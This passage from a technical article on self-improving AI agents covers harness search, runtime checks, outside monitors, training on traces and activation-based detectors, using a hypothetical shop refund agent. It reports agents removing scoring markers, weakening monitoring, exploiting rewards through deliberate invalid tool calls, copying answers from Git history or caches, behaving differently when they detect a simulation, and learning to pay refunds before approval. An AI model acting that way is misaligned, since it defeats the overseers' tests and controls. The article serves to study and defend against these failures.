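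The researchers attribute the gains to preventing mistakes that the model was already able to avoid, such as submitting code that doesn't compile or editing a test file that the benchmark later replaces. Code that doesn't compile made up 70% of the detected mistakes in C++ but less than 10% in Go. Where the model rarely made such mistakes, a better harness had little to fix. This may also explain part of the disagreement with Wang and colleagues, who started from a more developed harness and mostly used stronger models. But TransHarness suggests that strong models in mature harnesses can still benefit, at least when the search uses varied tasks.

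Some systems try to prevent changes that suit only the search tasks. *HarnessCompass* (2026) has a gate that rejects edits that refer to particular tasks. After two rounds with this gate, the pass rate on 450 unseen tasks rose from 51.6% to 58.4%. For the refund agent, such a gate would allow "confirm the order number" but reject "kettle complaints in June are usually about order 4417".

An agent can also overfit to its model. The harness in *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026), whose design TRIAGE builds on, had step and time limits tuned to GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort. When the same model reasoned for longer, it ran out of time on more tasks. If the shop changes its model after a year of self-improvement, it should retest the harness, because the old gains may not carry over.

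### Safety and abilities that wear away

A change can improve the measured score while damaging something that nobody measured. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) describes a simulated customer-service agent that stored its past conversations and their ratings. Its behaviour was stable for about 50 conversations. It then granted an unreasonable refund request and got a high rating. From this it learned to associate refunds with good ratings, and by conversation 60 its safety had collapsed. The refund agent could learn the same lesson if the shop measured success only by customer satisfaction.

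The researchers also wrote memories for 40 situations in sales, service, medicine and finance. Given these memories, leading models of 2025, including GPT-5, repeated whatever had earned good ratings, even when it harmed the customer or the company, at an average rate of 71.8%. Without the memories, the rate was zero. This shows how easily a misleading history can influence an agent, but because the researchers chose the memories, it doesn't show how often agents build up such a history on their own.

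In another experiment, a coding agent wrote down strategies from three rounds of ordinary software repairs. With those strategies in its input, its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Changing the workflow around a model can also reduce refusals. An optimiser added a seemingly harmless step that generates three answers and combines them. This step tended to favour the most detailed answer, even when the answers were malicious programs, and refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%.

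Changing the prompt undid only part of the damage. Telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decision raised refusals to 66.9%. The same instruction reduced harmful choices in the 40 situations from 71.8% to 51.4%. A shop that lets its agent learn should therefore include unreasonable refund requests in every round of testing, as well as the failures it wants to fix.

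An agent's ordinary abilities can also get worse. *Insights Generator* (2026) describes a system that had improved an agent that fills in spreadsheets until it scored 0.80. In the next round, without a new analysis of the traces, the system added a sentence telling the agent to write its best estimate when unsure about a value. Because of this one sentence, the agent filled in many cells that should have been left blank, and its score fell to 0.58. The score was no better after another round. The instruction sounds sensible, so a reviewer who read it without running the tests might well have approved it.

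Old traces can also do harm. In *Looping Is Not Reliability* (2026), a model received working programs along with traces of their execution. It broke 34 of 135 programs when the traces came from an earlier state of the program, but 4 when the traces were current. A smaller model also did the most harm with old traces, though the difference between the two models may be due to chance. The refund agent's Sunday review should therefore use only traces from the current version, which it can identify by the manifest number in each trace.

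Other people's changes can also weaken an agent's abilities. *EvoHarnessBench* (2026) tests agents while their supplied tools, skills and fellow agents change over time. In the worst case, performance on earlier abilities fell by 34.7%. Methods that helped an agent learn to use new parts did not reliably protect its old abilities, so the paper recommends measuring the two separately. The shop could keep one group of tests for the failure it wants to repair and another for everything the agent could already do, each with its own threshold.

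### Failures the agent can repair but doesn't report

A self-improving agent also needs to know when to start another round of improvement. *Blind to What They Can Fix*, from November 2026, tested this with agents that write programs which run without calling a model at each step. The agent improves its program over several rounds and writes runtime checks for it. A failed check raises an alarm, which can call the agent back. Whether a new version is kept depends only on how well the program does its task, so nothing in the loop rewards good checks.

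The researchers used five domains: two arcade games (Seaquest and Kangaroo), a survival game (Craftax), a simulated web service that adds and removes servers, and AppWorld, where the program compiles a daily report from several applications. They then changed the environment. In Seaquest, for example, divers who needed rescuing began to swim away from the submarine. Isolated model sessions that had not seen the programs wrote most of the changes, and the researchers kept only those that left the task possible.

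Each program ran for ten episodes under each change. It counted as failing if its average score was less than half of what it had been:

failure if (score after the change) < ½ × (score before the change)

On AppWorld, two earlier definitions had produced too few failures, so a day's report counted as a success only if all of it was correct. A monitor or a program's own checks missed a failure if they raised an alarm in fewer than half of the ten episodes. The table shows the main results for programs written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

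| Domain | Failures | Missed by the program's own checks | Missed by an outside monitor | Working programs on which the outside monitor raised an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 168 | 52% | 5% | 69% |
| Kangaroo | 22 | 55% | 18% | 58% |
| Web service | 25 | 64% | 0% | 52% |
| AppWorld | 28 | 89% | 61% | 40% |
| Craftax | 8 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The outside monitor learned the normal range of many simple statistics from 20 earlier runs. It caught most failures in three domains, but also raised alarms for many harmless changes. In Craftax it was useless, because it raised an alarm on 68% of days even when nothing had changed. A simpler rule did better where the program could observe its own successes. It raised an alarm when an episode had fewer than half the usual number. In Seaquest, Kangaroo and the web service, this rule missed only 7% to 9% of failures and raised alarms on at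 most 11% of programs that still worked after a change.

A program's own checks can miss a failure if the event they test stops happening. In the swimming divers example, one program checked that touching a diver adds one to the number on board. After the change, the submarine never touched a diver, so the check never returned a result, and rescues fell from 3.6 per episode to zero without an alarm. The refund agent could fail in the same way. If the delivery company changed its status codes so that every returned item appeared to be still in transit, the agent would stop paying refunds, and a check that each refund matches its order would never fail.

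The agents could repair most of these failures when someone called them. The researchers called Codex after every failure in three domains without telling it what had changed. Of the failures for which the program had raised no alarm, Codex repaired 69 of 77 in Seaquest, all 37 in the web service and all 55 in AppWorld. The repaired Seaquest programs kept 81% of their original performance under the change, up from 5% before the repair.

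To measure the effect of missed alarms, the researchers replayed ten-day deployments in which the environment changed before the fourth day. In Seaquest, a failing program achieved 35% of its normal value if the agent was never called. Letting the program's own checks call the agent raised this to 46%, and the outside monitor raised it to 81%. Replacing the agent with a perfect repairer, but still relying on the program's own checks, added only one percentage point because those checks so seldom called for a repair in time.

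Codex wrote much better checks when its instructions included an extra paragraph explaining that the program would run unattended and that only a failed check could call the agent back. In new Seaquest programs, the share of missed failures fell from 69% to 6%. All 16 programs checked that rescues kept happening within a certain time, which no earlier program had done. In AppWorld, the share fell from 95% to 0%. A program there can't directly check whether its report is correct, so Codex wrote checks that compared answers obtained in different ways, such as a filtered list against the full one.

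Three open models gained little from the same paragraph. Adding it reduced the share of AppWorld failures that Qwen3.8-27B missed from 94% to 84%, but the share rose from 86% to 100% for gemma-4-31B and from 51% to 87% for Mistral-Medium-3.5. Mistral's 51% was misleading, because half of its original programs raised an alarm every day.

A repair can make a program perform worse in its original environment. Of 58 repairs by Codex in AppWorld, one cut a program's performance there by more than half. Each of the three open models did this in more than a fifth of its repairs. If the delivery company later restored its old status codes, a repair made in the meantime might fail, so the shop should test each repair with both the old and new codes.

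The evidence for the high miss rates is strongest in AppWorld, where the researchers repeated the experiment with 16 new programs. The other domains have few programs or few kinds of change. In Seaquest, for example, five changes caused 187 of the 295 failures across all program types, including those without checks. The uncertainty ranges for the miss rates in those domains extend well below one half.

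### What the agent must not be able to edit

An agent can sometimes write good checks for itself. In AppWorld, Codex's informed checks caught every failure, while the outside monitor missed most. But an improvement loop may keep a version with worse checks if that version scores higher on the task. Telling the agent what the checks are for helped Codex but not the open models, so the shop can't rely on an instruction alone.

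An agent may also change the measurement instead of its behaviour. In one Darwin Gödel Machine experiment, researchers tried to stop an agent from inventing tool results, and their scoring code looked for special markers in the logs. One version of the agent got a top score by removing the markers, although its instructions said not to change them. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened the company's monitoring.

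The shop could divide control like this:

| Part | What the agent may do | What stays outside its control |
|---|---|---|
| Notes, skills and prompt | Propose new versions | The decision to put a version into use |
| Test suite | Suggest new cases | Existing cases, held-out cases and their oracles |
| Acceptance rule | Read it | The thresholds and the count of attempts |
| Runtime checks | Write additional ones | The outcome monitor and the alarm |
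| Traces and ledger | Read them | The original records |
| Payment limit | Ask for a change | The $200 limit and the approval records |

The agent shouldn't be able to read the held-out cases, because it could write their answers into a skill without changing any tests. It also needs to run under an account that has no permission to change the files and settings in the last column. An instruction in the prompt not to change them would still leave the agent able to do so, and the agent could rewrite the instruction in a later round.

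The outside monitor can be simple. The shop could count refunds paid, refusals and repeat complaints, and compare the counts with normal levels. This would detect the problem with the delivery codes, because refunds would drop sharply. It would work less well if the agent paid the usual number of refunds but to the wrong customers, so the shop would still want to keep the agent's own checks and have people read a sample of conversations.

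False alarms are the main drawback of this arrangement. An alarm could first start a lightweight, read-only diagnosis, and lead to a repair only if outcomes have got worse. In the web-service experiment, the outside monitor remained more valuable than the program's own checks until each call used up the equivalent of 3.7 days of normal work, even though many of its calls were unnecessary.

The protected parts also need maintenance. If the shop starts to sell furniture, its old tests and normal refund levels will no longer fit, and someone has to approve new ones. Before each release, developers can break a copy of the system on purpose, for example by changing the delivery codes, and measure what share of the failures trigger an alarm. *Blind to What They Can Fix* recommends reporting this share alongside the task score. An acceptance rule that includes it would favour changes that keep good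 checks, as long as the agent can't see which failures the developers will cause.

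## Feeding traces and internal state back into training

When the refund agent looks up order 4471 for a customer who asked about 4417, the shop can add a check to the harness or a line to the prompt, but the model remains just as prone to confusing similar numbers. Training changes the model's weights, so it can make the mistake rarer even where no check applies. Developers of coding agents increasingly train their models. Jiang and colleagues list 39 representative models, dated February 2025 to May 2026, for fixing software issues, and 24 of them use reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training makes the choices in its better attempts more likely.

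### What the harness holds and what the model computes

During a run, an agent has internal state in both the harness and the model. The harness holds the plan, the conversation so far, retrieved notes and pending tool calls. The model computes activations, the numbers each layer of its network produces as it processes text, and attention weights, which set how much each token draws on the tokens before it.

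| Who is looking | Harness state | Activations and attention |
|---|---|---|
| The shop, renting a closed model | All of it | None |
| The shop, running an open-weight model | All of it | All of them |
| The vendor of a closed model | Only what each request contains | All of them |

A customer of a closed model gets the output text, a token count and sometimes a summary of the model's reasoning. The shop can see the model's request for order 4471, but not the computation that produced the number. It also can't change the weights unless the vendor sells further training as a service.

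### One failed refund as training data

The developer traced the failure of the run with the wrong order to the lookup of order 4471. When the lookup used 4417 instead, nine of ten continuations succeeded. The shop can now use the failed run and its corrected versions for training in several ways.

| Signal | What the shop takes from the runs | What training does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered demonstration | A corrected run that ended well | Makes the model's choices in that run more likely |
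| Preference pair | The same conversation with both lookups, 4417 marked as better | Raises the probability of 4417 relative to 4471 |
| Critic | Successful and failed runs with labels | Teaches a second model to score new runs |
| Outcome reward | 1 for a correct refund, 0 for anything else | Favours every choice in runs that beat the average |
| Step reward | A penalty for the wrong lookup only | Makes that one choice less likely |

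A model trained on only this conversation might just become more likely to output the number 4417, so the shop needs many such failures with different orders and products. The retrained model then has to pass the same gates as any other change, including a regression suite of conversations not used in training. If it passes, the shop uses its traces for the next round of training.

### How an outcome reward can teach a bad habit

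A common form of reinforcement learning, GRPO, runs the same task several times and compares each run with the group. In its simplest version,

advantage of a run = its reward − the average reward of the group

Training makes every choice in a run more likely if the run's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose the agent handles the kettle complaint ten times and succeeds six times. Each success has an advantage of 0.4 and each failure −0.6. If the wrong lookup occurs in all four failures and in one success, where the agent noticed and recovered, its advantages add up to −2.0. The right lookup occurs in the other five successes, so its advantages add up to +2.0. Searching the notes happens in every run, so its advantages add up to zero. Training therefore discourages the wrong lookup, even though no one labelled it as the faulty step.

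Training on outcome rewards goes wrong when a bad process produces good outcomes. For example, an agent might run a $250 refund task ten times, with an oracle that checks only that the ledger shows one refund and an approval. In five runs the agent asks a supervisor first, and one supervisor refuses because the request is poorly explained. In the other five it pays first and asks afterwards, and every supervisor approves because the money has already gone. The average reward is 0.9. Relative to that average, paying first totals +0.5 and asking first totals −0.5, so training pushes the agent towards breaking the approval rule. If the reward also requires approval before payment, the totals become −2.0 for paying first and +2.0 for asking first.

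Long runs also weaken the signal because one mistake among hundreds of calls hardly affects the final reward, so training seldom removes it. *Introducing Composer 2.5*, a May 2026 announcement by Cursor, which makes a coding tool, gives the example of an agent that calls a tool that doesn't exist, sees an error and carries on. To correct such mistakes, Cursor inserts a short hint just before the faulty turn, such as a list of the available tools, which changes the probabilities the model assigns to its next tokens. For that turn only, training then moves the model's probabilities without the hint towards those with it. The reward for the whole run still applies. In the refund run, the hint would be a reminder to copy the order number from the customer's message. Cursor gives no figure for how much the method contributed.

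The customer's next message can supply such a hint. *OpenClaw-RL* (2026) describes a system that learns during use from what follows each action, whether that is a reply, a tool's output or a change on the screen. *Rethinking Agentic Reinforcement Learning In Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a judge converts what follows into a score for the step, and any correction in it becomes a hint like Cursor's. For example, the reply "No, I meant the kettle" would provide both a score and a hint.

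All step-level methods depend on finding the right step. Using the violation log that Barke and colleagues built, their judge found the critical step in 43% of retail failures, so a team that relied on that system to place hints automatically would misplace more than half of them. A misplaced hint may do little harm if the model's choice at that step was already good, but a misplaced penalty would discourage that choice.

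### Training through the harness that the agent already has

Training software used to run the agent's loop itself, which meant that a team had to rebuild its agent inside the trainer. *Agent Lightning* (2025) separated the two, and demonstrated this on agents that write database queries, answer questions from retrieved documents and solve maths problems. The harness runs as usual but sends its model calls to an address that the training system controls. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Lightning v1.0*, describe the rewritten system. Their trainer receives only pairs of a request and a reply:

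(p₁, a₁), (p₂, a₂), (p₃, a₃), …

Whatever the harness does between two calls, such as retrying a payment or trimming old messages, remains hidden from it.

This makes it hard to define a single training example. The trainer can join all the calls of a run into one long text only if each request begins with exactly the tokens of the previous call. The harness passes on text rather than tokens, and the same text can be split into tokens in different ways. A model may write "having" as "h" and "aving", and the next request may contain it as "hav" and "ing". The match can also fail when the harness summarises the conversation or starts a second agent. In the coding experiments, only 36% of runs remained a single example, and the average run produced 2.4 examples.

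Suppose one successful refund run is split into three examples and one failed run stays whole. The average reward is 1/2 if the trainer counts runs and 3/4 if it counts examples, so counting examples halves the successful run's advantage from 1/2 to 1/4 for reasons unrelated to the refund. He and colleagues average over runs and also give each run equal weight when updating the model. Changing only the average lowered the validation score from 35.0% to 33.1%, while making both changes raised it to 38.2%. They kept about 400 tasks for testing, so chance could explain much of these differences.

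After training on about 6,000 tasks, Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, solved 56.4% of SWE-bench Verified, up from 41.8%. To choose the tasks, the researchers ran the model four times on each candidate and dropped those it always solved, because the model learns by comparing attempts at the same task, which requires their rewards to differ. During training, the agent found ways to copy the answers, either by searching the project's Git history for the correct version or by downloading the original source code. The researchers then hid the history and blocked most network access. The training tasks were bugs that the dataset's makers had inserted into real Python projects, so the experiment did not test whether a model can learn from its users.

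### Learning from real users

Live use produces many traces, but few come with a known outcome. In *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied about 152,000 pieces of work that people had given to the coding agent OpenHands. In 6% of cases they knew whether the project had accepted the resulting change, and in 4% they knew how much of the agent's code had survived into the final version.

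To use the rest, they had a language model label every piece of work for 24 features visible in the trace, such as skipped tests, a misunderstood request or a user asking the agent to undo something. They then trained a smaller model, the critic, to predict both the features and the outcome. The critic takes about one second per piece of work, compared with 17 seconds for the model that wrote the labels.

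Critics trained only on benchmark runs did no better than chance at predicting real outcomes, with an AUC of 0.45 to 0.48. The best critic trained on real use reached 0.69. It was good at choosing among finished attempts. On benchmark tasks where some attempts succeed and others fail, it picked a successful one out of eight 73.8% of the time, compared with 57.9% for a random choice. Its value for training was much less clear:

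| Runs used for further training | SWE-bench Verified tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 46.6% |
| A random selection | 46.2% |
| Runs the critic scored highest | 47.8% |
| Runs whose code survived in full | 50.4% |

The critic's selection gained six tasks out of 500, which is less than an unchanged agent's score can vary between two passes. Using known outcomes gained 19. For the refund agent, the equivalent of surviving code might be a payment that nobody reverses and a customer who doesn't complain again within two weeks. The shop would probably gain more from collecting those outcomes carefully than from a better critic.

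Users sometimes provide the right answer as well as a verdict. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a code-completion model on the code that developers at Tencent Cloud left in their files. The system records the text before and after the cursor, waits until the developer moves on, and treats whatever is now between the two as the correct suggestion. Another model trims it to a suitable length. The acceptance rate for suggestions rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. A shop whose staff edit the agent's draft replies could use the edited versions in the same way. But a code suggestion is a single step, while a reply may depend on several lookups, and the edited version wouldn't show which one had gone wrong.

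Cursor runs the fastest cycle on a full agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company retrains its coding model, Composer, about every five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens from live use, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the weights and runs its evaluation suites. If there is no significant regression, the new version goes live. Because the cycle is short, almost all the training data comes from the current version. This matters because the rewards are noisy and older data would make over-optimisation more likely. In an A/B test, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13% and response times fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or margins of error.

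Composer also learned to exploit the reward. Cursor at first discarded runs with invalid tool calls, so the model began making such calls deliberately when a task looked likely to fail. The company now counts these calls as failures. Later, the model started asking questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The team changed the reward after monitoring showed the rate of edits falling. The refund agent could similarly avoid penalties by asking every customer for another photograph. It would never pay a wrong refund, so a reward based only on payments would count this as success.

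Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to hide with real users than in simulated tasks, because each exploit leads to a complaint. This holds for coding, where the user soon notices missing code, but less well for the shop, where a customer who receives an undeserved refund has no reason to complain. Simulated tasks have no real user to complain. Composer 2.5 solved one by recovering a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file, and Cursor found out only through monitoring agents. In *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, an interview on the website of the investor Sequoia Capital, Cursor's Federico Cassano says the model can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one and then behaves differently.

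### Why the skill may stay in one harness

A team that retrains its model and later replaces its harness may lose some of the gains from retraining. *Learning What vs. Learning How* (Lee, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes knowing how to solve a task from knowing how to work a particular interface. With no further training, a small open model, Qwen3-4B, solved between about 4% and 36% of a set of medical-records tasks, depending on the harness. It also solved some tasks in the weaker harnesses that it failed in the best one.

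The researchers then trained the model on a stronger model's successful runs. Training on runs from one harness improved results in that harness but in some cases reduced them to near zero in another. To separate solving a task from operating a harness, they wrote exercises that state every operation, leaving the model only to carry them out in the target harness. On a test of conversations with several tool calls, the model scored 8.5% after training on real tasks in other harnesses, 32.5% after the exercises alone and 58.8% after both. The model had apparently learned how to solve the tasks but couldn't apply this through an unfamiliar interface. Reinforcement learning reduced performance in other harnesses much less. One possible reason is that it trained the model only on tokens the model had written itself, whereas training on the stronger model's runs also included each harness's own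 text.

This affects how a team should compare harnesses. Mu, Shen and Shu (2026), in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*, write the result of an agent as

result = ceiling of the harness − mismatch of the model

The ceiling is the best result the harness allows, and the mismatch is how far the model falls below that through its own poor decisions. Suppose the shop's current harness has a ceiling of 92% and its model, trained in that harness, loses 2 points, for a pass rate of 90%. A new harness has a ceiling of 97%, but the model loses 12 points in it and scores 85%. The shop would reject the new harness, although further training there might raise the pass rate to 95%. In experiments on small web tasks, every harness that had a higher ceiling but lost such a comparison beat the original agent after further training.

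Several groups propose varying the harness during training so that the model depends less on any single harness. *OpenForgeRL* (2026) trained one version of a model in a harness called ZeroClaw and another in ZeroClaw, OpenClaw and Codex together. The first version gained 3.3 points in OpenClaw and 4.6 in Codex, neither of which it had used in training. The second gained 9.5 and 20.3 points in those harnesses, and also did better than the first in ZeroClaw. Because the second version had trained in all three, its larger gains don't measure transfer to new harnesses.

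A more controlled study, *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (Le, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), found little benefit. It trained a model on recorded runs from four harnesses and tested it in those four and a fifth. Across the four training harnesses, the average gain was 0.48 points with one way of computing advantages and 0.77 with another. Neither produced a significant gain in the fifth. The best and worst harnesses differed by 7.1 points, far more than the gains from training. The model solved only about 6% of tasks, so it had few successes to learn from. A stronger model might gain more.

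The proposals also differ in how they vary the harness. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes production harnesses as poorly suited to this, because their parts are so entangled that a developer can't change one mechanism alone, and instead builds many small harnesses from one minimal loop. *Harness Scaling for Generalizable Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses 18 structured configurations. *HarnessBandit* (2026) decides how much training each harness gets, based on whether its runs still differ in reward and whether its updates would help in other harnesses. *Harness-S* (2026) uses variants of one harness to rescue runs that fail in the original. Its gains carried over to Claude Code and OpenClaw, but scores there stayed below those in its own harness.

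A team with one agent may not need training runs from a variety of harnesses. *CoTrace* (2026) found that small sets of runs from the harness in use improved a model, while much larger sets pooled from related harnesses did not. Variety is more useful to a vendor whose model has to work in harnesses its customers haven't written yet.

### Reading the model's activations

A trace shows what the agent did, and a team that runs an open-weight model can also look at what happened inside the model. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Go Rogue*, built a detector called AcMAS for systems of several agents, where an attacker may have taken over one of them. For each reply, it takes the activations of the model's last layer at the final token, a list of numbers h. Beforehand, it has averaged such lists over many normal runs to get μ. Its alarm score is

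δ = 1 − cosine similarity of h and μ

The score is near zero when h points in the usual direction and rises as h turns away from it. AcMAS flags an agent whose score exceeds a threshold. AcMAS achieved an F1 of 0.94 when the agents worked in fixed rounds and 0.93 when they didn't. Detectors based on the pattern of messages between agents achieved 0.72 and 0.38, respectively.

These scores don't give the number of false alarms in ordinary use. If a fifth of the tested agents were compromised and precision and recall were both 94%, the detector would have flagged about 1.5% of healthy agents. With the same error rates, if only one agent in 1,000 were compromised, about 6% of the detector's alarms would be real.

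When AcMAS finds a deviation, it moves the activations part of the way back towards μ while the agent keeps working. Systems with this correction completed 97% of their tasks, compared with 83% when the defence isolated suspected agents. The correction doesn't change the weights, so the model is still the same when the next attack occurs.

*To trust or not to trust* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) uses attention to judge the messages that agents send each other. The researchers built a set of more than 20,000 messages, most of which break one or none of six requirements, such as accuracy, relevance and clarity. For each requirement, their tool A-Trust fits a simple statistical model to how strongly each part of the attention mechanism responds to a message. On unseen messages, its scores separated good from bad more clearly than ratings from GPT-4o. A language model wrote many of the messages,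 so the violations may be tidier than real ones. The surrounding system filters out suspicious messages and keeps a record for each agent, but again doesn't change the model's training.

Persona vectors, a method Anthropic researchers and their collaborators introduced in 2025, come closer to doing that. The researchers prompt a model to show a trait, such as flattery or inventing facts, then to avoid it. They subtract the average activations in the second case from those in the first, which gives a direction that represents the trait. A team can measure how far a model moves in that direction during training, or look for training examples that would push it there. The researchers also added the vector to the activations while training on flawed data. The data then changed the weights less, so the trait was weaker when they removed the vector.

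Teams can also compare the internals of two versions of a model by running both on the same text. In 2025, OpenAI researchers compared models before and after training on bad advice and found that a feature associated with toxic characters had become more active. Its activity helped predict which versions would behave badly in general, and training on a few hundred good examples largely reversed the damage. If the shop retrained an open model on refund conversations, it could check for similar changes before customers used the new version. Some internal differences will be harmless, so the shop would also need a null test that compares two models trained on the same data with different random seeds.

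### Leaks, private data and spoiled diagnostics

The shop has to set its test conversations aside before training starts. If 30 customers complained about the same faulty kettle, splitting by conversation would put near copies in both the training and test sets. To avoid this, the shop could keep all conversations about certain products, or all complaints after a certain date, out of training.

Traces also contain names, addresses and purchases, and a model can memorise its training text. The shop can delete a note from the agent's memory within seconds, but removing a conversation from the weights may require retraining from an earlier version of the model. The shop should replace personal details with invented ones before training and record which traces went into which version. It can also limit whose data it uses. Dong and colleagues trained on the work of Tencent Cloud's own developers,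 and the improvement extended to outside users.

Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in October 2026 that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned, so screening for harmful content is not enough. A detector can also become unreliable once developers train a model against it, because the model may learn to evade detection while keeping the behaviour. The shop could therefore use one detector to choose training data and reserve another, along with a sample of human reviews, for testing the result.

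### How much of the loop has run

| Work | Source of the traces | Finds the faulty step | Changes the weights | Result with live users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Lightning v1.0, by He and colleagues | Constructed tasks | No | Yes | None |
| Rubric critic, by Wang and colleagues | Real users | No, labels whole pieces of work | Yes | None |
| Echo, by Dong and colleagues | Real users | Users supply the correction | Yes | Better, for code suggestions only |
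| Real-time training, by Jackson and colleagues | Real users | No | Yes | Slightly better |
| Composer 2.5, by Cursor | Training runs | Yes, for chosen behaviours | Yes | No separate figure |
| AcMAS, by Xu and colleagues | Test systems | Finds the compromised agent | No | None |

Cursor's five-hour cycle shows that a company can train a new model on live traces, run it through an evaluation suite, release it to users and measure an improvement. The cycle leaves out two steps from the refund example, locating the mistake and testing a correction. Composer 2.5 includes a version of those steps, but without a measurement of what they add. None of the systems in the table starts from a live failure, confirms its cause by rerunning a corrected step, trains on that correction and then measures the benefit to users. A check in the harness for the wrong order number would take an afternoon to write,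 so the shop has reason to save training for mistakes that no check can catch.
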